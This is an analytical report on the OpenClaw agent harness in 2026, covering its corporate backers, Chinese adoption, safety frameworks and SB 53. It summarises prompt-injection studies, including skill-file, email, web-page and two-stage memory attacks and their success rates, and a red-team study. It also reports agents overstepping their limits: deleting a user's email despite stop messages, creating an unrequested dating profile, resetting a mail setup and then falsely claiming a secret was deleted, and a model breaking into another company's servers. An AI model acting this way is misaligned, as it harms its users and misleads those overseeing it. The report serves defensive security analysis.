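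NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs* argues that businesses can control NemoClaw because OpenClaw's licence lets them read and change every part of the harness. This is true for businesses with enough engineers to do so. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said at GTC that every company in the world needed an OpenClaw strategy. NVIDIA would benefit from this because it sells chips, and agents that run all day need a lot of them. The foundation reports that Siemens, Synopsys and other industrial firms are building engineering agents on NemoClaw that cut chip checking from weeks to hours, but it gives no measurements.

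### Chinese companies and Beijing's limits

OpenClaw was especially popular in China, where people called using it "raising lobsters". According to the notes on Steinberger's talk, the Chinese user base was larger than that of any other continent. Chinese programmers adapted OpenClaw to work with the country's messaging apps and with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Tencent, which owns WeChat, and the model developer Z.ai both announced services based on OpenClaw. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also contributed to the project, according to the same notes.

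These companies had reasons to welcome someone else's harness. Users could switch models easily, which helped the companies win customers from competitors, and agents use so much text that each new user could bring a model developer a lot of business. Tencent also benefited because an assistant controlled by chat gave people another reason to stay in its apps.

Tencent has also provided full-time maintainers and set up a direct line through which the project and Tencent's internal security team share information about vulnerabilities. This should help patches reach Tencent's users faster.

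In March 2026, the Chinese government restricted OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, which hold sensitive records. The restrictions covered office computers. Officials cited the risk of data leaks and unauthorised deletion, and the agents' energy use. The worry about deletion was realistic, as Summer Yue's lost email had shown. Private companies continued to sell OpenClaw services to other customers.

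At the same time, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres were announcing measures to build an industry around OpenClaw. Investors looked for shares that might benefit from what they called the "lobster trade". The local measures did not necessarily conflict with the central government's warnings, since a government can reasonably want businesses to experiment with a new product while keeping it away from bank records. But the warnings did little to make OpenClaw safer for a shopkeeper who installed it because a city was promoting it.

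### What the companies' support achieved

A company that contributes to OpenClaw can change how the program works, which a company that only restricts subscriptions can't do. The Codex route, for example, gave OpenAI a large part in how OpenClaw handles OpenAI's models. Contributing companies could also pay for dull but necessary work. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that such agents are insecure by default because they combine untrusted material, independent action, add-ons and deep access to a computer in one loop. The paper treats this as a general software engineering problem, not a fault peculiar to OpenClaw. If it is right, fixing the design takes months of skilled work, which a volunteer project would have struggled to supply.

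Some evidence suggests that the extra resources helped. The gateway is harder to expose by accident, and the project now has paid engineers and a second security team at Tencent. It is harder to show that the money caused any particular improvement. The rate of new security advisories had more than halved by mid-April, before the foundation was fully operational, possibly because researchers had found the easy flaws or moved on. Even with paid help, two releases in late April caused enough trouble that Steinberger published a post called *OpenClaw Had a Rough Week*.

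In *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?*, the technology writer John Battelle (2026) doubted that a project so useful to large companies would stay open. He recalled his earlier argument that agents can't serve their users properly while they depend on the big technology companies' business models. So far the code has stayed open and OpenClaw still works with competitors' models. But the maintainers acknowledge that OpenAI's models, when run through Codex, currently get the most complete experience in OpenClaw, which gives some support to a milder version of his concern. They say they want to bring the same improvements to every model, and the experimental tool search is a start. For now, users have a practical reason to prefer models from OpenAI, which employs OpenClaw's author.

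The companies also brought OpenClaw to more people while its default settings were still unsafe. OpenClaw was already popular when Altman announced the hire, but a flat-rate ChatGPT plan made it cheaper to leave an agent running, and Huang's endorsement made it sound like something a responsible company should have. In the summer, the foundation claimed that 4.5 million new "claws" were appearing every week. It didn't define a claw, and that rate would add 234 million in a year, so the figure probably counts short-lived or automatically created agents as well as new users. Even if only a small fraction were new users, many people would be relying on the default settings.

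Most of the strongest protections went to organisations. OpenAI's employees have a compulsory sandbox for Codex, Scout's customers have Microsoft's controls, and NemoClaw's users have OpenShell. Someone who downloads OpenClaw at home and signs in with ChatGPT gets an agent that runs commands without asking for approval, even after version 2.0. OpenAI is well placed to change this because its software now runs the commands for these users and one of its employees decides the defaults. It could work with the foundation to turn on auto-review for new ChatGPT subscribers and let experienced users switch it off.

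## How much of the danger lies in the model

Even with every flaw in OpenClaw patched and every malicious skill removed, the agent would still read email and web pages from strangers, some of which may contain hidden instructions. Who can do the most to prevent these attacks depends on whether their success is determined mainly by the model, which its developer trains, or by the harness and its permissions, which OpenClaw's maintainers and users control.

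Researchers disagree about whether an agent's safety depends primarily on its model. *ActBench* (Yao, Liu et al., 2026) concluded that it does. Four months earlier, *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) had concluded that safety depends on the model and the harness together. But in both experiments, changing the model affected the attackers' success rate about four times as much as changing the harness did.

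### One harness, many models

Wei and colleagues wrote 120 test cases for OpenClaw agents in invented workplaces, such as a clinic, a law office and a finance team. Each user asked only for ordinary work. The researchers hid the attack in a skill file, in an email that seemed to come from a colleague, or on a web page. Each conversation lasted 64 turns, and the agent met the hostile text around turn 46, after it had read much of the workspace. An attack counted as a success only if the agent completed the harmful action. They ran each case three times and took the majority result.

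| Model on OpenClaw | All cases | Web page | Email | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |

The models ranked in the same order for all three hiding places. Skill files were the most dangerous for every model, probably because OpenClaw presents them as procedures to follow. The researchers refined many of their attacks by watching how Sonnet resisted earlier versions, so its lead doesn't seem to come from easy tests. Age may explain part of the lead, because DeepSeek V3 was more than a year older than Sonnet.

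Sonnet never forwarded credentials or destroyed files in these tests, while GPT-5.1 did each about 60 per cent of the time. There were only about 15 cases of each kind, so the results don't prove that Sonnet never would. Even Sonnet, the safest of the five models, leaked sensitive data in 65 per cent of the cases designed to make it do so.

Attacks on Sonnet also succeeded less often when the researchers changed the contents of the workspace or shortened the conversation, while keeping the model and harness the same. In eight of the data-leak cases, Sonnet gave away all 40 of the secrets that the researchers had planted. When they replaced colleagues' names with job titles, it gave away 19, apparently because it had been trusting emails from names it recognised. On eight of the finance cases, cutting the conversation from 64 turns to 10 lowered the attack success rate against Sonnet from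 77.5 to 50.0 per cent.

Yao and colleagues tested newer models in August. They prepared 300 ordinary tasks in two versions, one clean and one with a hostile passage in material that the agent had to read. They ran all the tasks with each of 15 models, using the same May 2026 version of OpenClaw. Attacks succeeded 10.1 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 37.8 per cent against GPT-5.5 and 94.4 per cent against DeepSeek V4 Pro.

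Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 scored the same on the clean tasks, but attacks on Grok 4.5 worked 83.9 per cent of the time, more than eight times as often as attacks on Opus 4.8. The safer models weren't safer because they did less, and users can learn almost nothing about how easily a stranger can redirect a model from how well it does the job.

Some developers' newer models resisted attacks much better than their predecessors. Attacks succeeded 70.4 per cent of the time against Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and 35.7 per cent against Kimi K3. For MiniMax, the rate fell from 75.4 per cent with M2.7 to 25.0 per cent with M3. The harness was the same throughout, so these drops are the clearest signs that a developer can remove much of the risk without anyone changing OpenClaw. It is unclear from these results whether the developers trained specifically against prompt injection or the newer models were better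 at understanding what their users wanted.

An attacker can also try more than once, which matters for an agent that reads new mail all day. Attacks on Qwen3.7 Max succeeded on the first attempt in 37.7 per cent of cases and at least once in three attempts in 54.7 per cent. For Opus 4.8, the figure rose only from 10.7 to 13.7 per cent.

The two tests used different attacks, so their percentages can't be compared. Sonnet 4.6, the only model in both, had a failure rate of 40.0 per cent in the first and 20.0 per cent in the second. Neither test included Claude Opus 5.5, which OpenClaw users could choose by November, and the August test included no Google model.

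### One model, many harnesses

Wei and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.6 on two other harnesses. Attacks succeeded 45.8 per cent of the time on NVIDIA's NemoClaw and 48.6 per cent on Nanobot, a lightweight alternative, compared with 40.0 per cent on OpenClaw. On Nanobot, email was more dangerous than skill files, which suggests that a harness can change where an agent is vulnerable as well as how often attacks succeed.

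The researchers ran 40 cases for each hiding place on OpenClaw, but the percentages for NemoClaw and Nanobot fit 24. (NemoClaw's 58.3 per cent for email, for example, is 14 out of 24 and can't come from 40 cases.) If they left out some workplaces, the remaining cases may have been harder or easier, which would skew the comparison. Even with identical cases, a gap of 8.6 percentage points could easily be chance in a test this small.

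NemoClaw's result is still surprising, because NemoClaw adds NVIDIA's OpenShell controls to OpenClaw and should have done better. The likely explanation is that many of the attacks didn't require anything that OpenShell forbids. For example, an agent that copies a password into a report its user asked for is writing a file it has permission to write. The researchers also intercepted all outgoing actions for safety, so they may have counted some attempts that NemoClaw's network rules would have stopped.

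Yao and colleagues compared six harnesses, all running DeepSeek V4 Pro. Attack success rates ranged from 73.7 per cent on QwenPaw to 94.4 per cent on OpenClaw, with Claude Code at 81.4 per cent. OpenClaw may have done worst partly because of how the researchers selected the attacks. They kept only those that had worked every time during development, which would have raised OpenClaw's rate if they had developed the attacks on it.

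The choice of harness made the most difference to attacks on memory, which makes sense because the harness controls which memories the model sees and in what form. In attacks meant to plant a false record, agents met between 24 and 98 per cent of the attacker's criteria, depending on the harness. In attacks meant to expose credentials, the range was 40 to 97 per cent. In attacks meant to make the agent misuse a tool, agents met at least 91 per cent of the criteria with every harness.

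Unfortunately, Yao and colleagues compared the harnesses only with the most vulnerable of their 15 models. When a model follows nearly every hidden instruction, any harness has many attacks to block. With Opus 4.8, the harnesses might differ less because few attacks would get past the model, or a good harness might stop most of the few that did.

The third experiment had different results. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and five versions of it from Chinese companies. They used 205 test cases in 13 categories, which follow the stages of a computer break-in from scouting to sabotage. The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 16 per cent on MiniMax's MaxClaw to 55 per cent on Tencent's QClaw.

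For four of the six agents, this design can't separate the model's effect from the harness's. For example, QClaw ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and Zhipu AI's AutoClaw ran on GLM-4.6V, so the two agents differ in both model and harness. QClaw's score therefore doesn't establish that Claude is a dangerous model or that Tencent built a dangerous harness.

Two cleaner comparisons vary the model and then the harness. On OpenClaw, 40 of the 205 attacks succeeded with GPT-5.4 mini and 50 with Kimi K2.5. On KimiClaw, Moonshot AI's own version of OpenClaw, 84 succeeded with the same Kimi K2.5. Changing the harness made more than three times as much difference as changing the model. Wang and colleagues attribute KimiClaw's higher number to its heavier use of tools and more permissive settings, which is plausible, but they didn't test either separately. KimiClaw did better at not sending data out, leaking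 nothing in 15 tests, while OpenClaw with the same model failed three. KimiClaw's website refuses messages that contain certain sensitive terms, which may have helped.

Here is how the controlled comparisons line up.

| Experiment | Kept the same | Changed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | OpenClaw | Five models | 40.0% to 75.0% |
| Wei and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Three harnesses | 40.0% to 48.6% |
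| Wang and colleagues | OpenClaw | Two models | 19.5% to 24.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Kimi K2.5 | Two harnesses | 24.4% to 41.0% |
| Yao and colleagues | OpenClaw | 15 models | 10.1% to 94.4% |
| Yao and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Six harnesses | 73.7% to 94.4% |

Wang and colleagues' result conflicts with the other two less than it seems to. Many of their tests directly instruct the agent to do something an intruder might do, such as list the machine's network connections. A computer's owner often has a good reason to list them, and an agent that refused would be annoying. The other two groups hid the instruction in material the agent was reading for its user. Of OpenClaw's 40 failures with GPT-5.4 mini in Wang and colleagues' tests, 26 were in the two scouting categories, so the total probably overstates the harm. Wang and colleagues also assert that agents are much riskier than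 the same models on their own, but they report no results for the models alone.

Yao and colleagues tested 15 models but only six harnesses, which explains some of the fourfold difference, since a range tends to widen as researchers test more things. It is much harder to explain the fall from 94.4 to 10.1 per cent between models on the same harness this way. The choice of model seems to matter more than the choice among today's harnesses when the danger comes from hidden instructions. The harness may matter more when someone can already give the agent orders, though the evidence for this is a single pair of products.

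### Permissions and scanners

The three experiments measured how often an attack diverts an agent that already has broad access. None of them changed only the permissions, so they can't show how much damage a stricter setup would prevent. Some of that is clear without an experiment, since an agent that can't send anything out can't forward a password, whichever model it runs on. The model affects how likely an attack is to work, while the permissions limit how much damage it can do.

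Yao and colleagues measured some protections that a harness could add. Cisco's skill scanner flagged 270 of the 300 hostile cases, but it also flagged 90 of the 300 clean ones, and many users would probably turn off a scanner with that many false alarms. AgentDoG, a monitor that judges the agent's whole course of action, raised only eight false alarms but missed 133 attacks. The tools only had to label the cases, not stop an agent in the middle of a task.

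### Attacks that outlast the conversation

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) points out that both April experiments covered only single sessions. But a hostile sentence saved in an OpenClaw agent's memory, instructions or skills can reappear in every later conversation, where the model may read it as guidance from its owner.

In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in October with 330 cases, seven harnesses and four models. They split each attack into two stages. In the first, the agent encounters outside material designed to make it save a harmful instruction. In the second, the instruction is already in the agent's files, and they tested whether the agent acted on it during a later task. For most combinations of model and harness, more than half of the attacks succeeded. The combinations that resisted more attacks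 lost a lot of usefulness.

These rates are for attacks that Li and colleagues tested on OpenClaw before including them, so an ordinary user would encounter far fewer successful ones. Still, the rates are evidence that newer models haven't solved the problem. Because the attacks have two stages, the model's developer and the harness's maintainers also have separate chances to prevent harm. The developer can train the model to be suspicious at both stages. The maintainers could require the owner's approval before an agent rewrites its own standing instructions, which would block many first-stage attacks even if the model failed to detect them.

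### Two weeks in a live laboratory

Prepared test cases leave out much of what happens when people talk to an agent for days. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to try to break six OpenClaw agents over two weeks. Each agent ran on its own isolated server, had an email account and access to a group chat, and could run commands without restriction. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The Kimi and Claude agents worked in separate chats and faced different tests, so the study can't show which model was safer. It also doesn't give failure rates, because its purpose was to find out what could go wrong.

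In one case, a researcher emailed a secret to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and then pressed it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it eventually offered to reset its whole mail setup and did so once the researcher confirmed. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the mail company's server, and the owner had lost the agent's email connection.

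Several things failed here, and fixing any one might have prevented the damage. The model chose a drastic step when it could have suggested changing the secret password. The harness let an outsider approve an action that should have required the owner's approval. The setup lacked a simple delete tool but allowed a complete reset. A benchmark would record all of this as one failure and attribute it to whichever part the researchers were varying.

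Another agent, Jarvis, refused a researcher's direct request for a social security number, but handed over the full email containing the number when the researcher asked for that instead. This was mostly the model's mistake, since it missed a danger in the second request that it had recognised in the first. But a harness that kept outsiders away from the owner's mailbox would have made the mistake harmless.

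The behavior of the two Opus agents suggests that safety is not a fixed property of a model. When a researcher sent both the same request to move a file, one refused and the other complied. They used the same model and harness, so the difference must have come from their earlier conversations, saved notes or chance. The agent that refused later warned the other, and the two agreed to be more careful.

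The agents also resisted many attempts to misuse them. One refused to forge the sender's address on an email, despite several attempts to present the request as a harmless exercise. Another refused to alter stored messages, even after a researcher pointed out that it was technically able to. When a researcher tried more than 14 ways of getting an agent to pass hostile instructions to other agents, it refused every time.

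Shapira and colleagues distinguish failures that better engineering could fix from deeper ones that may need a different kind of system. The missing delete tool is of the first kind. One of the deeper problems they describe is that a model receives instructions and other text as a single stream of tokens and can't reliably tell them apart. They conclude that prompt injection is a structural feature of these agents and can't be fixed like an ordinary bug.

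This is a strong reason not to expect any model to be completely safe, and no model in the experiments above was. It counts less against relying on developers to reduce the risk, because a structural weakness can still become much rarer, as it did between Kimi K2.6 and K3. The harness can also check which account sent a message, which the model can't verify. It can then refuse commands from everyone but the owner, whatever the message contains, provided it checks an identifier that the sender can't change.

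The study also showed that a model developer can interrupt an agent it didn't build. An agent running on Kimi K2.5 repeatedly stopped with an unknown error while answering questions about Hong Kong politics and about censorship in AI models. The researchers traced this to Moonshot AI's service. These interruptions didn't protect anyone, but a company that can cut off an answer about a jailed newspaper owner could presumably also cut off a tool call that would send out someone's passwords.

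### Harm without an attacker

Some of the best-known OpenClaw failures involved no hostile text. In February, an agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. The harness was mainly at fault, because it dropped her instruction to wait for approval when it condensed the conversation. The model couldn't follow an instruction it no longer had, but it might still have hesitated before deleting so much mail, as a careful human assistant would have. It is also hard to separate the harness's fault from the model's, because OpenClaw in that period prompted the model to save important information before condensing a conversation, which in principle gave it a chance to keep the instruction.

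Yue gave the agent broader permissions than the task needed. She had asked only for suggestions, so permission to read her mail but not delete it would have been enough, and the agent then could not have deleted anything even if it forgot her instructions. Her messages telling it to stop had no effect, possibly because OpenClaw normally queues new messages behind the work in progress. A stop command that the harness carries out immediately, without going through the model, would avoid that delay.

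It is harder to tell how much the model contributed to the problem in the second case. AFP reported in February that a computer science student had set up an OpenClaw agent to explore its abilities and connect to agent platforms such as Moltbook. The agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners on their owners' behalf, and began screening matches. He hadn't asked for the profile and felt that it didn't represent him.

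The harness does not seem to have malfunctioned. The model interpreted a broad instruction broadly, and the permissions let it open an account in his name without asking. A better model would probably have recognised that publishing a description of someone's love life needs a specific request. Developers can train a model to make this judgement, but it is hard to write into a harness as a rule, because signing up for a dating site looks much like filling in any other web form.

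Tighter permissions would also have been a greater drawback for the student than for Yue. She could have had her list of suggestions from an agent that couldn't delete anything. The student wanted an agent that would try things he hadn't thought of, and approving each new account would have meant doing much of the exploring himself.

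## Whether any developer applied its safety framework

No model developer appears to have publicly applied its safety framework to OpenClaw. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had frameworks in force when the project spread in January and February 2026, and all three took other steps that affected its users. The frameworks gave the developers little reason to go further, because the thresholds in them cover what a model can do, and OpenClaw mainly changed what existing models had access to.

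### The frameworks in force in early 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied until 24 February 2026, set thresholds for two dangerous abilities: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and automating AI research. A model reached the lowest weapons threshold if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree. It reached the lowest research threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and apply stronger safeguards.

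Anthropic's safety framework set no threshold for cyberattacks, but listed them as an ability the company would keep assessing, with examples such as large, hard-to-detect network intrusions. A criminal who used Claude to run such an intrusion would have fit this category, but most of the worry about OpenClaw was about harm to its users.

The policy did recognise that a harness can make a model more capable. Evaluators had to consider the "scaffolding", or harness, that a realistic attacker might use. A model was also due for reassessment after six months of improvements in techniques such as prompting and scaffolding. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure. A popular new harness therefore didn't trigger a reassessment by itself, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could order one at any time.

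Two other clauses came closer to covering OpenClaw. One required Anthropic to document how models under its stronger deployment standard would meet that standard even in "a third-party partner's environment". This phrase most naturally refers to a company that hosts Claude on its own cloud. A hobbyist running OpenClaw with an API key isn't obviously a partner, and the model still runs on its usual servers. The other clause committed Anthropic to prepare for severe jailbreaks (wording that gets a model to ignore its safety training) and severe vulnerabilities in its released models, including by "restricting access in safety emergencies that cannot otherwise be mitigated."

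Claude's weakness to prompt injection could count as a vulnerability in a released model, though the policy didn't define "severe" and committed Anthropic only to having and rehearsing procedures. Anthropic could have used this clause to justify cutting off OpenClaw in early February, but there is no public sign that it considered doing so.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harms as large as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three abilities: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems improving themselves. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

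OpenAI's text is more explicit about agents than Anthropic's. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, any agentic system that substantially advances what AI can do, and any significant change in how people can use an existing model. The last category is the strongest reason for a review involving OpenClaw. OpenAI opened its paid ChatGPT plans to OpenClaw on 1 May, and Codex later became OpenClaw's default harness for OpenAI's models. Opening the plans was plainly OpenAI's own decision about how people could reach its models.

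However, the framework applies to a change only if it could plausibly take a model over a threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed. OpenClaw users could already run the same models with an API key, so the 1 May decision made their agents cheaper without making the models more capable. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it didn't need a new review. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, settles unclear cases, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish a decision that something is out of scope.

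The same document discusses models that cause severe harm on their own, "whether due to misalignment or subversion by an adversary." An adversary can subvert a model through prompt injection. The suggested safeguards include limits on an agent's internet access, credentials, file access and persistence, human approval of its actions, and a log that nobody can edit. OpenClaw's default settings lacked nearly all of these. But OpenAI describes the list as illustrative, and the safeguards apply to models that have reached High and to harm on the scale of thousands of casualties. OpenAI may also rely on other safeguards, such as training the model well or monitoring its use, and would have to when someone else sets up the agent, because the deployer decides what the agent can reach.

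Google's equivalent was version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025). It defines Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose severe risks without extra measures. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. Google DeepMind (2025) said it also applies protections below these levels as part of normal development. Training Gemini to resist prompt injection could be one of these protections, in which case Google would do it whether or not OpenClaw existed.

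Repeating any of these companies' capability tests with OpenClaw as the harness would probably have produced similar results. OpenAI already tests with the best scaffolds available, and a general-purpose assistant is unlikely to beat a harness built for the test. Access to someone's email doesn't increase a model's knowledge of pathogens. The frameworks also mainly address malicious users and models with bad goals of their own. With OpenClaw, the user was usually innocent and the attacker was a stranger who had written a web page or a skill.

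### What changed during 2026

Anthropic replaced its safety policy on 24 February, while OpenClaw was still growing quickly. The first version had committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem, in which the least careful companies would set the pace if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires a Risk Report every three to six months on all the models Anthropic has released.

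One of the new thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", along with some capacity to act independently and deceptively. That description somewhat resembles OpenClaw, but the threshold concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, which is far more serious than an assistant leaking its owner's passwords. Anthropic expects the sabotage risk to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors, and perhaps later in governments.

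The new policy has no threshold for cyberattacks either. Anthropic deals with those in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's law. According to Anthropic, the framework also covers weapons, sabotage, loss of control and the company's response to safety incidents, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

On 17 April, Google published version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which added a new kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in some areas. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered this an improvement but found the new governance section thin and noted that the framework still depends on Google's own judgement.

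OpenAI added a second framework in May and announced in August that it was rewriting the first. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. One of its unreleased models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader tightening of its standards and not just a reaction to the break-in.

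No developer is known to have responded to OpenClaw with a safety framework process like the one OpenAI followed for Astra, the model it was then preparing. OpenAI judged that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. After more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. Each step followed from an assessment of what OpenAI's own model could do.

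These revisions mostly concerned what happens inside the companies. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* was calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run could continue. This was a sensible priority, because an OpenAI model had just attacked someone else's servers. Anthropic had also found evidence of similar break-ins by its models during testing. As a result, the safety staff who might have examined outside agents had more urgent work for much of the year.

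### OpenClaw in the developers' documents

Anthropic's and OpenAI's early frameworks date from spring 2025, before OpenClaw existed. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy, and none of the reasons it gives for the updates between February and May involves OpenClaw. The main sections of version 3.4, on thresholds, Risk Reports and governance, don't mention OpenClaw either.

A log entry from 10 February, at the height of interest in OpenClaw, concerns Claude Opus 4.6, which some OpenClaw users were running. Anthropic had determined that the model didn't cross its threshold for automating AI research, but it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that the model did. It therefore published a report on the risk of the model committing sabotage. The report dealt with a model pursuing its own goals, which is a different danger from a stranger's email redirecting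 it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't mention OpenClaw in its sections on risks, safeguards and incidents. OpenAI named OpenClaw in its post about securing persistent agents, but that post is about the agents OpenAI runs itself. Anthropic and Google gave commercial and technical reasons for restricting subscriptions.

This silence is weak evidence about what the companies did internally. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions, but mainly for its own staff. OpenAI also has an internal plan for responding to AI safety incidents. It may learn of these incidents from support tickets, the press or activity outside its own services. Someone at OpenAI could have read about Summer Yue's deleted email, assessed it under this plan and closed the case without announcing it. Anthropic's Risk Reports can contain redactions, and a system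 card, the technical document published with a new model, might discuss OpenClaw without anyone noticing.

Some developers may have had no safety framework to apply. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, lists twelve companies that had published one. None of the twelve is Chinese. OpenClaw users could choose models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and attacks on several of these models succeeded far more often than attacks on Claude. Microsoft and NVIDIA, which are both on the list, built products on OpenClaw and promoted them by citing their security controls.

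### Prompt-injection tests and a talk about coding agents

The prompt injection tests in developers' system cards are the best candidates for an exception. They measure the weakness that most worried OpenClaw's critics, and OpenClaw users benefit from any improvement as soon as they switch to the newer model. Willison (2026) pointed to a short section on prompt injection in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, published in June. He thought the developers' training seemed to be making these attacks much harder.

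Willison was discussing an OpenClaw agent running on Opus 4.6 that had withstood 6,000 attempts to trick it. If those attempts had been independent and equally difficult, the result would suggest that fewer than about 1 in 2,000 such attempts succeed. But they weren't a random sample of attacks, and Willison warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through. He still advised against using such an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

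A prompt-injection test isn't necessarily part of a safety framework, even when it appears in the same system card as the framework's results. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported such tests in a section on agent safety, separate from its section on the Responsible Scaling Policy, and no threshold in the policy depended on the scores. Anthropic was already testing for prompt injection before OpenClaw was widely known.

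The link is stronger at OpenAI. Its Preparedness Framework lists "instruction hierarchy" training among the possible safeguards for a High model. This training teaches a model to give its developer's and user's instructions priority over text it comes across. A prompt-injection test could therefore provide evidence that a safeguard required by the framework works. But that evidence would be about the model in general, and OpenAI would have needed it for its own agents anyway.

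In a 2025 talk, an OpenAI engineer also described safeguards for coding agents as part of the Preparedness Framework. This fits the framework's text, which recommends sandboxes and human approval and cites the tests of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, as an example. The talk predates OpenClaw and dealt with first-party products, so it wasn't a response to the project. But it suggests that OpenAI thought its framework could cover an agent's permissions, at least when OpenAI had built the agent.

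Some OpenClaw users now run Codex, whose safeguards OpenAI may have designed with its safety framework in mind. OpenClaw leaves one of these safeguards, auto-review, off by default.

Framework safeguards that run on a developer's servers can reach OpenClaw users more directly. A developer can block dangerous requests about weapons or hacking whether they come from its own app or from OpenClaw. The safeguards for Astra probably work this way. They make it harder to misuse an OpenClaw agent for a serious cyberattack, but they do much less to stop an agent from forwarding its user's password, because the request to send an email looks ordinary.

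### How the other measures differ

A safety framework requires a developer to do more when a model is more dangerous. Most of what developers did about OpenClaw did not depend on how dangerous their models were, so it was not an application of their frameworks.

Anthropic's complaint about the name "Clawdbot" had nothing to do with the program's safety or Claude's capabilities. The company based its billing rules on how much text agents processed and whose harness they used.

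Terms of service are harder to separate from a safety framework. Anthropic's 2025 framework counted enforcing its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do with Claude, among the basic safeguards for every model. If Anthropic had closed an account for using OpenClaw to write malware, it would have been applying one of those safeguards. The subscription restrictions enforced different rules about which software could use a personal login.

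Product security work comes closest to applying a safety framework, because it at least aims to prevent harm. Microsoft's February advice to keep OpenClaw off ordinary work computers probably protected more people than a framework review would have. But security staff work on flaws of every size, including ones that could hurt only one user, and they would want to fix an exposed gateway however capable the model behind it was. A safety framework covers a few extreme risks and can require a company to delay its own product.

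A safety framework carries obligations that the other measures don't. A company can reverse a billing change the next month, as Anthropic roughly did, but if it finds that a model has crossed a threshold in its framework, its published policy requires it to act and usually to explain itself. A developer that restricts an agent for commercial reasons avoids both obligations, even if some of its staff were also worried about safety.

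### Critical safety incidents under California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) turned parts of these voluntary policies into law on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

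The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

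A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's second framework uses similar figures, far below the thousands of casualties in its Preparedness Framework.

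None of the best-documented OpenClaw cases meets this definition.

| Case | Closest part of the definition | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes Summer Yue's email and ignores her messages to stop | Loss of control | No death or bodily injury |
| An agent creates a dating profile its owner didn't ask for | Loss of control | No death or bodily injury |
| Researchers at HiddenLayer take lasting control of an agent through a web page | Loss of control | A demonstration that injured nobody |
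| Malicious skills on ClawHub infect users' computers | Catastrophic risk | No known loss anywhere near $1 billion |
| Ash tells a researcher that it has deleted a secret when it hasn't | Deception | It misinformed a user and did not get around its developer's controls |

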